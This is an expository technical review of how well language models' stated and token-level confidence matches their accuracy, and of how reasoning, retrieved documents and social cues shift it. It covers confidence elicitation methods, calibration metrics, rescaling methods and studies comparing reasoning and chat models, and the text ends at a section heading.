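# How reasoning, added information and social cues affect the calibration of language model judgements

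## What calibrated judgement is and what can disturb it

A language model's judgement is calibrated when its confidence, meaning the probability it gives that its answer is correct, matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Weather forecasters have long worked to this standard. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Calibration has become a practical matter for language models because many of them now work as agents that take actions, such as sending a payment or changing a file, and somebody has to decide which actions they may take unsupervised.

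Suppose an agent handles refund requests for a shop. For each request, it makes a decision and states its confidence that the decision is right. It acts alone if its confidence is at least 90% and otherwise asks a person.

A shop can derive the 90% threshold from how much harm a mistake does, using a rule that *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) applies to grading models' answers. Suppose a right action earns one point, asking a person earns nothing, and a wrong action loses L points. If the chance of being right is p, acting earns p − (1 − p)L points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 9 the threshold is 0.9, so a shop that picks 90% has in effect decided that one wrong refund does as much harm as nine right ones do good.

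The rule only works if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose the agent acts on 100 requests, each at 95% confidence. If the model is calibrated, 95 decisions are right and 5 are wrong, for a total of 95 − 45 = 50 points. If only 80 are right, the total is 80 − 180 = −100, and the shop would have done better without the agent. Underconfidence does less harm and is easier to overlook. A model that is right 95% of the time but puts its confidence at 85% never acts.

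Calibration doesn't make a weak model useful, though. A model that is right on 60% of requests and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but it hands every case to a person. The agent must be accurate to do any useful work, and calibration then lets the shop know which of that work it can leave unchecked.

Two models can be equally accurate and both calibrated, yet differ in discrimination, which is how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two calibrated models are each right on 92 requests in 100. The first has no discrimination because it gives 92% confidence every time. The agent therefore acts on every request, makes eight mistakes and earns 92 − 72 = 20 points. The second gives 99% confidence on 80 of the requests and 64% on the other 20. The agent acts on the 80, makes on average less than one mistake and earns about 72 points,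 while a person reviews the other 20, where the agent would have made about seven mistakes.

### How a model arrives at an answer and a confidence

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program picks one and adds it to the text. The model learns to assign these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate well.

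A model's token probabilities can be used to measure its confidence. This works best when the whole answer is a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and found that the largest models' probabilities for the letters were well calibrated. Open questions are harder because the same right answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president", and the probability is split between the wordings. A deeper problem is that each word in a sentence can follow naturally from the ones before it, and so be probable, even when the claim is false. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows".

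Alternatively, researchers can ask the model to state its confidence as a number or a phrase, which is called verbalized confidence. The advantage is that the stated confidence refers to the claim rather than to its wording. But it is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the token probabilities or the facts.

Pretraining pushes a model's token probabilities towards calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a model put systematically too much probability on the texts it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training would make that correction. Later training optimises for other things and isn't guaranteed to keep the model calibrated. The paper reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement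 learning and visibly less so afterwards.

Kalai and colleagues show that even a calibrated pretrained model must make mistakes, because some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern and can't be worked out from anything else. Under simplified assumptions, the model's rate of false statements about such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays in the training data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

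### Reasoning, added information and social cues

A model's calibration depends on the conditions it works under, and a model deployed as an agent rarely faces the conditions it was tested under. It may reason briefly or at length, it reads documents, and people tell it their opinions.

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so these written steps change the probabilities of the answer. A reasoning model is trained to write long chains of thought in which it explores, checks and revises. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out letter by letter and correctly answers 1.

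Higher accuracy doesn't always come with more informative confidence. Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-4 grade-school mathematics problems and asked for an answer and a confidence level. With a plain prompt, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 31 percentage points, but confidence still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence about 81% of the time, counting ties as half. When the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis, accuracy reached 93.6% and the gap shrank to 6.4 points, a large improvement in calibration by the usual measure. But GPT-4 now gave 100% confidence on every problem, so its confidence was useless for finding mistakes, and the refund agent would have acted every time.

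Added information usually reaches a model through retrieval, which finds documents and places them in the prompt, but it can also be a hint or a tool's output. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. When the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance of being correct. This rose appropriately to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. They also tested hints for mathematics problems. Hints that belonged to a different problem lowered the predicted chance of success, which was also appropriate. Worked solutions that ended in a wrong answer produced lower predictions than good ones, but still partly misled the model. This last result is a concern for anyone who runs an agent on documents of mixed quality.

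Social cues are information about what a user, an expert, a majority or another model thinks, or about who will judge the answer. An opinion can be evidence, so a model that gives way to a chemist on a point of chemistry may be doing the right thing. Sycophancy means moving further towards a user's view than the evidence in it warrants, so a changed answer alone doesn't establish sycophancy. Xiong and colleagues used models' tendency to give way as a test of confidence. They added misleading suggestions of the form "I think the answer might be ..." to the prompt and treated an answer that survived them as more trustworthy, on the theory that a model wavers mainly where it is unsure. For GPT-3.5, this separated right from wrong answers better than the model's stated confidence did. But when an agent receives one such remark and answers once, the remark can still sway it, and there is no other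 answer to compare. Tone alone can also matter. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), phrases of high certainty in a prompt lower the accuracy of the answers.

Each of these influences can change a model's answers, its confidence or both, so accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions. For example, a model might answer 60% of a set of questions correctly with an average confidence of 62%. When it reasons first, its accuracy rises to 75% and its average confidence to 95%. Its calibration is now much worse despite the gain in accuracy, because its overconfidence (mean confidence minus accuracy) has grown from 2 percentage points to 20. If nearly all of its answers now exceed the 90% confidence threshold, the agent acts on nearly all of them and gets about a quarter wrong. A misleading remark from a user could do the reverse, removing the overconfidence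 while lowering both accuracy and average confidence to 50%.

### From early findings to current models

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5 and similar models were poorly calibrated when answering questions. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues found that their larger models could judge whether their own proposed answers were true, and could learn to predict which questions they would get right, although these predictions were often badly calibrated on kinds of task they had not been trained on. Xiong and colleagues then asked five models, up to GPT-4, to write down their confidence. Most of the numbers were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and well above the models' accuracy. Developers can now train for calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a reward that falls when a model is confident and wrong, or right and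 unsure. But overconfidence persists in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

The most recent comparable figures for the leading models of late 2026 measure something slightly different, how often a model guesses when it can't give the correct answer. They come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the test puts 3,000 open questions to each model once, without tools. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines what the firm calls the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined to answer.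 The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and states that abstaining is better than a wrong answer.

| Model | Guessing rate | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum effort) | 55% | November 2026 |
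| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% | November 2026 |

The October figures are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). "Effort" is the setting that controls how much a model reasons. Earlier rates, such as the 81% that Jackson and colleagues recorded for GPT-5 in 2025, are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced and revised many of the questions in October.

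A spread from 4% to 59% is very wide for models of the same generation, and differences in knowledge don't explain it. GPT-6.2 Astra, at the top of the range, had the second-highest share of correct answers, after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Older models with similar knowledge can also differ in how often they give false answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models recall about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama gave false descriptions for 30% and Gemma for 59%, because Llama abstained more.

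None of this measures calibration, because the test doesn't collect confidence ratings to compare with how often the model is right. A model might guess often because it overestimates its chance of being right. It might also correctly estimate that chance at 40% and answer anyway, in which case its confidence would be well calibrated. A model with a very low rate may be too cautious, declining questions it would have got right.

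Language models probably guess partly because tests have rewarded it. Kalai and colleagues found that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

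The published figures can be converted into points for the refund agent if partly correct answers are ignored. Artificial Analysis reports that Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and was wrong on 11% of the remaining 42%, or nearly 5% of all questions. Argon was correct on 48% and wrong on about 2%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 on the firm's index, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. Together with its guessing rate, that score implies about 65% correct and 17% wrong. Carbon leads the index with 54, ahead of Opus with 48 and Argon with 46. Under the shop's penalty of nine points per error, Argon leads with about 29, Carbon gets about 16, and Opus gets about −90 despite having the most correct answers. However, the prompt did not mention this penalty. A model told the penalty may abstain more, and Kalai and colleagues propose that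 tests state it for this reason.

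## How to elicit confidence and score it

To compare its confidence with a threshold, the refund agent needs that confidence as a number. A developer can get one by asking the model for it, reading the model's token probabilities, or asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. These methods can give very different numbers for the same answer, so the choice of method can change what the agent does.

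### Three ways to obtain a confidence

Verbalized confidence needs only the model's text, so it works with any model, and it adds only a few tokens to each answer. The developer can ask for the confidence together with the answer or in a second request. The developer can also have the model list several candidate answers with a probability for each, and keep the most probable one. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found in *BAS* that this can reduce overconfidence.

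Verbalized confidence typically clusters near the top of the scale and depends on how the request is worded. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models on trivia and mathematics questions. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. The same models were then offered a choice between passing, which scored nothing, and answering, which gained one point if right and lost two if wrong. Answering has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% confident should never pass. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had claimed at least 90%. A third format, with five labels from "certain" to "no idea", produced a ranking of the answers almost unrelated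 to that from the 0–100 numbers, with a correlation of 0.13, where 1 would mean the same ranking.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares requests for confidence that use different words and scales, such as 0 to 1 or 0 to 10, and finds that the confidence of larger models varies less from one request to the next. But in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), which tested DeepSeek and Sonnet models on trivia, switching between equivalent prompts moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of the answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8, so an agent using that threshold would treat those cases differently because of wording alone.

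A model can also express confidence in phrases such as "I think" or "definitely". According to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), earlier research found that such phrases are often better calibrated than other methods that need only one response and no access to the model's internals. But someone has to assign a probability to each phrase, and what a phrase stands for depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o answer the same multiple-choice questions in five languages and include an expression of certainty in each answer. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions were weak, while in Mandarin 80% were strong. Across the languages, about 15% of the answers with strong expressions were wrong, although annotators had reserved that category for absolute or nearly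 absolute certainty.

Token probability takes just as little extra compute, because the model calculates it anyway, but developers can use it only if the company running the model returns it, and the leading companies increasingly don't. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they have turned reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the field for token probabilities as "always empty" when developers call Claude models through OpenAI's software kit. A developer's forum post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash don't return them either, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. In practice, the method is mostly for people who run open-weight models themselves.

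The typical fault of token probability is that it depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and measured its probability after different prompts. (For answers of several tokens, they used the geometric mean so that long answers didn't score lower just for being long.) The average probability was 15% straight after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had produced the answer. The ranking of the answers changed too, with AUROC rising from 0.57 to 0.76. Verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, so it looked better than token probability measured after the bare question and worse than token probability measured after the original prompt. Developers who use token probabilities should measure them in the prompt the agent runs on and use those values to set the threshold.

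A chain of thought makes token probabilities a worse measure of confidence. If the reasoning ends by naming option C, the token "C" is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence but concluded that this bias undermined the comparison.

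Confidence can be measured by agreement among repeated samples. A language model picks each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and the confidence is the share of samples that give the most common one. This method needs only the model's text output, but ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one. For open questions, a program must also group answers that mean the same thing but are worded differently.

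Agreement between samples doesn't reveal a firm misconception, because the model repeats it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* describes nine errors by the DeepSeek model. In four of them, three further samples all gave the same wrong answer. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its samples agreed, according to *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026).

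### What the scores measure

Scoring requires only a confidence for each answer and a record of which answers were right. Let c be the confidence in an answer, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Overconfidence = mean of c − mean of y

Overconfidence measures whether a model is too confident or not confident enough on average, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on half of its answers and 50% on the other half, and is right 70% of the time in both halves. Its overconfidence is zero, even though each confidence rating is off by 20 points.

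Expected calibration error avoids this by comparing confidence with accuracy inside groups of answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, divide the range of confidence into equal intervals and sort the answers into them. If group m contains nₘ of the n answers, then

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − mean confidenceₘ|

In the example above, ECE is 0.20. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error or measure discrimination. It also depends on how many groups the analyst chooses. Ghosh and colleagues got an ECE of 0.050 with 15 groups and 0.034 with 10 for the same confidence ratings.

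ECE can also change when answers are marked differently, even if the confidences stay the same. Kim and Kang switched to a stricter marking rule, which lowered accuracy by about 11 points. Before the switch, token probabilities read after the bare question had mostly been too low and verbalized confidence too high, so the lower accuracy shifted the comparison in favour of token probability in all 15 model-dataset combinations they checked.

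AUROC measures discrimination over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, where a correct ranking gives the right answer the higher confidence:

AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence ratings, so halving every rating would leave it unchanged. A model can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still be far too confident for any fixed threshold.

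The Brier score covers both calibration and discrimination:

Brier score = mean of (c − y)²

If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score for an answer is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when c equals p. A model can't improve its expected score by misstating its confidence. The drawback is that a single number mixes several things together. If all the answers in a group share the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

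Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within the groups, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and it is higher when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well. Uncertainty is overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy), so it depends only on how many answers are right and falls as a model's accuracy rises above 50%.

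Ghosh and colleagues used this split to show how ECE can mislead. On 842 questions, confidence from the five labels had an ECE of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement among ten samples. But agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. The label-based confidence looked well calibrated because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%, but it did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. By contrast, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found agreement the weakest of the signals it compared, but that study took only three extra samples, which allow very few distinct values, and its models were much stronger than the small Qwen ones.

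Wu and colleagues propose the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which, unlike the scores above, includes the harm that a mistake does. It uses the refund shop's payoffs, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong action, where t is the threshold. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer given with confidence c scores c and a wrong one scores c + ln(1 − c). A wrong answer loses 1.4 points at 90% confidence and 3.6 at 99%, whereas the Brier penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. A perfect model scores almost 1, and a model that always abstains scores 0. GPT-4o solved 11.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems and scored −5.06, because it was very confident in many of its wrong answers.

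### A better score and a worse decision

An invented example shows how the scores can conflict. A model answers 100 questions twice, first without reasoning and then with it. Without reasoning, it gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 40 right, and it gives the other 50 at 60% confidence and gets 30 right. With reasoning, it gives all 100 answers at 95% confidence and gets 78 right. The agent acts on an answer when confidence is at least 80%.

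| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 78% |
| Mean confidence | 75% | 95% |
| Overconfidence | 5 points | 17 points |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.2005 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Answers acted on | 50 | 100 |
| Errors acted on | 10 | 22 |

With reasoning, accuracy and the Brier score both improve, but the agent acts on more than twice as many errors. A report that included only accuracy and the Brier score would therefore recommend reasoning without showing this increase.

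The Brier score improves because more answers are right, which lowers its uncertainty component from 0.210 to 0.172. This outweighs the changes in the other two components, which together raise the score by 0.034. Reliability worsens from 0.005 to 0.029, and resolution falls from 0.010 to 0 because the model now gives every answer the same confidence, so its confidence no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

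With reasoning, the agent makes 22 errors instead of 10 but also completes 78 tasks correctly instead of 40, so the error count alone doesn't show whether its decisions got worse. A threshold of 80% implies that a mistake loses four times as many points as a right action earns. The agent therefore scores 40 − 4 × 10 = 0 points without reasoning and 78 − 4 × 22 = −10 with it. If each mistake lost less than about 3.2 points, the agent would score higher with reasoning. BAS, which averages over all thresholds, falls from 0.34 to 0.29 with reasoning. For somebody choosing between two versions of an agent, the points earned at the real threshold are the most useful number, and the other scores help explain where the difference comes from.

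### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

When confidence is wrong in a regular way, a simple formula can adjust it. The two most common formulas work on logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. A single confidence c corresponds to the logit z = ln(c / (1 − c)), and the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a logit back into a probability.

Temperature scaling divides the logit by one number, the temperature T:

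new confidence = σ(z / T)

A temperature above 1 pulls confidence towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes it towards 0% or 100%. When a model chooses between several options, the method divides all their logits by the same T. Guo and colleagues point out that this doesn't change which option is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. They fit T on separate cases with known answers, choosing the value that makes those answers most probable. In one of their tests, fitting T reduced an image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

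Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one number and adds another:

new confidence = σ(az + b)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case of Platt scaling in which b is 0. Including b matters for the model without reasoning in the example, whose 90% should be 80% but whose 60% is already correct. Temperature scaling can't correct the 90% without making the 60% wrong, because any T above 1 lowers both. Platt scaling with a ≈ 0.55 and b ≈ 0.18 lowers the 90% to 80% and keeps the 60% where it is.

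For the model with reasoning, a temperature of about 2.3 lowers the stated confidence from 95% to 78%, which matches its accuracy. Its ECE drops to 0, but its AUROC stays at 0.5 because right and wrong answers still have the same confidence. All 100 answers are now below the threshold, so the agent makes no mistakes, but only because it acts on none of them.

### Why overconfidence grows with difficulty

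A fitted correction also assumes that confidence will be wrong by about the same amount on new cases, but there is good evidence that the amount depends on how hard the cases are. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 in a preregistered study, with the analyses fixed in advance. Five were reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six were chat models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The models answered general knowledge questions, logic problems from a law school admission test, and reading questions from a college admission test. They also judged whether supplied answers were true and estimated how long people would live. Across the question sets, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy 79%.

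The average combines overconfidence on some tasks with underconfidence on others. On the logic problems, GPT-4o's confidence was 86%, but it was right 36% of the time. On the reading questions, OpenAI's o3 was right 98% of the time, but its confidence was only 76%. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. Overconfidence on hard questions shrinks as questions get easier and turns into underconfidence on the easiest.

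Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, whose items differ in little besides difficulty, because logic problems and reading questions differ in other ways too. A typical item states that an American man has lived to at least 25, then asks for his age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 5 years of the truth. Other items change the sex, the age already reached or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. An estimate for a man who is already 80 is almost certain to be within 20 years of the truth, while an estimate for a young man is almost certain to be off by more than one year.

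Life tables list the probability of dying at each age, so LifeEval can use them to calculate the true probability that an estimate of a person's age at death is right within a given margin. Let qᵢ be the probability that somebody who reaches age i dies at that age. The chance that a person now aged a reaches age i is the product of (1 − q) over all the ages from a to i − 1. Multiplying this by qᵢ gives the probability of death at age i, and adding the results for every age within the margin gives the probability that the estimate is right. LifeEval can therefore compare each stated confidence with a known probability, whereas an ordinary test has only a single right or wrong outcome. The tables also show how well the best possible estimate would do, which measures difficulty without relying on anybody's judgement or the models' results.

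With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their estimates had only a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the chance of being right was 92.0%. Confidence rose as the task got easier, but only by 46 points, while the chance of being right rose by 82.

The reasoning models were much better calibrated than the chat models, with a mean ECE on LifeEval of 0.037 against 0.150. Their estimates were hardly better, with an average 54.2% chance of being right against 52.8% for the chat models. Perfect estimates would have had a 56.8% chance. The reasoning models also gave more precise confidence ratings, of which 61% were multiples of five, compared with 91% for the chat models.

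The difference can't be credited to reasoning alone, because the study compared models that differed in size, training and developer, rather than one model with reasoning switched on and off. The chat models also wrote a short explanation before most answers, and the grouping is rough. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, solved 97% of the logic problems, while the two Claude models in the reasoning group solved fewer than half.

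Some of the reasoning models may also have memorised the public life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check for this, and it found clear use of specific table values in more than 70% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the suspicious responses, the gap in ECE remained (0.044 against 0.133), but three of the five reasoning models had 45 or fewer responses left. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence because it showed almost no sign of memorisation and had an ECE of 0.037 on its 692 remaining responses.

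### Comparing like with like

Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to noise. Confidence is an imperfect signal of accuracy, so it changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Suppose a model's average confidence is always 40% plus half of its accuracy. On questions where it is right 80% of the time, its confidence is 80% and it looks calibrated. On harder questions, with 50% accuracy, its confidence is 65% and it is overconfident by 15 points. On easier questions, with 96% accuracy, its confidence is 88% and it is underconfident by 8 points. The model's calibration varies with the difficulty of the questions, even though it forms its confidence in the same way each time.

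The same thing happens when something makes the same questions easier or harder for the model. A useful document raises accuracy, and if confidence rises by only half as much, overconfidence falls even if the model is no better at recognising its mistakes. A misleading document has the opposite effect. Any change in difficulty therefore tends to change overconfidence, so a drop in overconfidence after such a change is weak evidence that the model judges its own answers better.

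A paired test gives the model the same items with and without the change, so a difference in scores can't come from one set of items being harder. The change itself may still have made the items easier, so several scores are needed. If accuracy rises and overconfidence falls but AUROC stays the same, the items probably just became easier for the model. If AUROC also rises, the model's confidence has become better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

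Pairing also makes it easier to tell a real effect from chance, provided there are enough items. Kim and Kang recommend resampling the paired results to get a range for the difference between two confidence signals, and reporting ECE as well as a ranking score such as AUROC. Rewording the prompt can by itself move up to 9% of answers across a threshold, so a careful tester would also run the unchanged items with a reworded but equivalent prompt. If adding a document moves 6% of answers across the threshold and rewording the prompt moves 5%, the document may have had almost no effect.

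## Whether to have the model reason before it answers

Reasoning usually makes a model's answers more accurate, but studies disagree about how it affects confidence, partly because "reasoning" covers two kinds of text. An ordinary chat model told to think step by step mostly writes linear reasoning, where each step supports the next and the last one gives the answer. A reasoning model writes exploratory reasoning, in which it also tries out other answers and sometimes backtracks.

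*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of both. A reasoning model had to name the country whose highest order is the Order of the Elephant. It first suggested Denmark, then considered Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway, found nothing in their favour and settled on Denmark, adding that it wasn't 100% sure. Another model cut this text down to a linear version, which gives Denmark as the answer because the order is associated with the Danish royal family. Both versions reach the right answer, but the linear one doesn't show whether any other country was a serious candidate.

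### Better stated confidence from reasoning models

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with chat models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. They took 1,000 questions from each of two sets of factual questions and four sets of harder multiple-choice questions. Every model worked out an answer, assessed its confidence and chose one of ten labels, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). The chat models also reasoned step by step, so the study mainly compares their linear reasoning with the reasoning models' exploratory reasoning.

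In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better than the chat model on every calibration measure in the main results. R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-Instruct, a chat model, make a good test because they were almost equally accurate on TriviaQA trivia questions (72.7% and 71.8%). The reasoning model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.042, against 0.129 for the chat model. The chat model gave more than 80% of its answers one of the top two confidence labels, while the reasoning model used a wider range, although it rarely went below 55%. The reasoning model's AUROC was only slightly higher (0.782 against 0.769), so most of the gain came from a better overall level of confidence, and little came from better separating right answers from wrong ones.

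Another pair of models shows that higher accuracy is not the only reason reasoning models look better calibrated. On NonambigQA, a harder set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was right less often than its chat counterpart GLM-4 (57% against 64%). Given the hard-easy effect, we would expect GLM-Z1 to be more overconfident, but it had the lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a clearly higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

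The figure of 33 out of 36 needs some correction. Both preprint versions of the paper report identical results, to three decimal places, for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 Thinking, on all six datasets. At least one set of results must be a mistake. Without these two models, the reasoning models still have a large advantage and do better in 21 of the remaining 24 comparisons. The count falls to 20 if ECE is also included for the multiple-choice questions, where the main results use only the Brier score and AUROC.

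The duplicated results are unfortunate because Qwen3 was the only model in the study that could switch its exploratory reasoning on and off, so comparing its two modes is the closest thing to a paired test. But Yoon and colleagues also report separate results for Qwen3 from an experiment in which models chose a label without stating its percentage range. With exploratory reasoning switched on, its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.169 to 0.079 and its AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.78. Its accuracy rose by only 2.5 points.

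### What in the reasoning helps

To see when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues cut off the models' reasoning at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 100%, and had the models give an answer and a confidence at each point. They used the factual questions because accuracy on these hardly changes as the reasoning proceeds. In one case, R1-Distill-Qwen was asked which Athenian set up the council of 500, and it correctly answered Cleisthenes at every point. Its confidence rose when the reasoning stated that he had created the council, fell when Pericles came up as a possible answer, and rose again once Pericles was ruled out.

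The reasoning models' calibration improved fairly steadily as they reasoned. Ordinary step-by-step prompting did not reliably improve the chat models' calibration and sometimes made it worse. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best with no reasoning and worse by the end of it.

The next experiment removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning. GPT-4.1 edited the text to take out either the hedging words, such as "I think" and "maybe", or the exploration and backtracking. The model then read the edited reasoning and gave its answer and confidence. These are the results on TriviaQA:

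| Reasoning before the answer | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedging words | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without exploration and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing exploration hurt calibration most. With only linear reasoning, the model's ECE was slightly worse than with no reasoning, although its confidence still ranked answers better. Removing explicit reflection on confidence had a much smaller effect. Prompting a model to "consider carefully how sure you are" should therefore help less than having it look for other answers.

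Removing the hedging words made the model overconfident, and it gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%. But AUROC improved, because the answers at 95% were mostly right and those at 65% mostly wrong. Hedging seems to lower confidence in general without identifying the mistakes very well. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models. Training for reasoning made models express uncertainty more often, but doing so often failed to predict whether the answer was right, or was associated with worse results.

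To make the reasoning linear, however, GPT-4.1 kept only the parts that supported the final answer. This removed the backtracking, but it also removed evidence against the answer and, in the Order of the Elephant example, all the hedging. Any of these changes could have raised the ECE. The experiment does show that a model becomes too confident in its answer after reading a one-sided case for it.

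Chat models can also benefit from exploration without further training. Yoon and colleagues put three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning into the prompts of three chat models. GLM-4 improved most. Its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80. The baseline was a two-step prompt that suited GLM-4 badly, and its ECE with the study's standard prompt was 0.084. But all three models had a lower ECE with the examples than with the standard prompt on both sets of factual questions.

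A possible explanation is that exploring alternatives partly replaces repeated sampling, which reveals the other answers a model might have given. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) treats a long chain of thought as another way to spend extra computation on this search, and examines whether a model needs it to state its confidence reliably. If this explanation is right, the content of the extra text should matter more than its length. Consistent with this, Yoon and colleagues found that making models continue after they had finished brought no reliable improvement.

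### How reasoning inflates token probability

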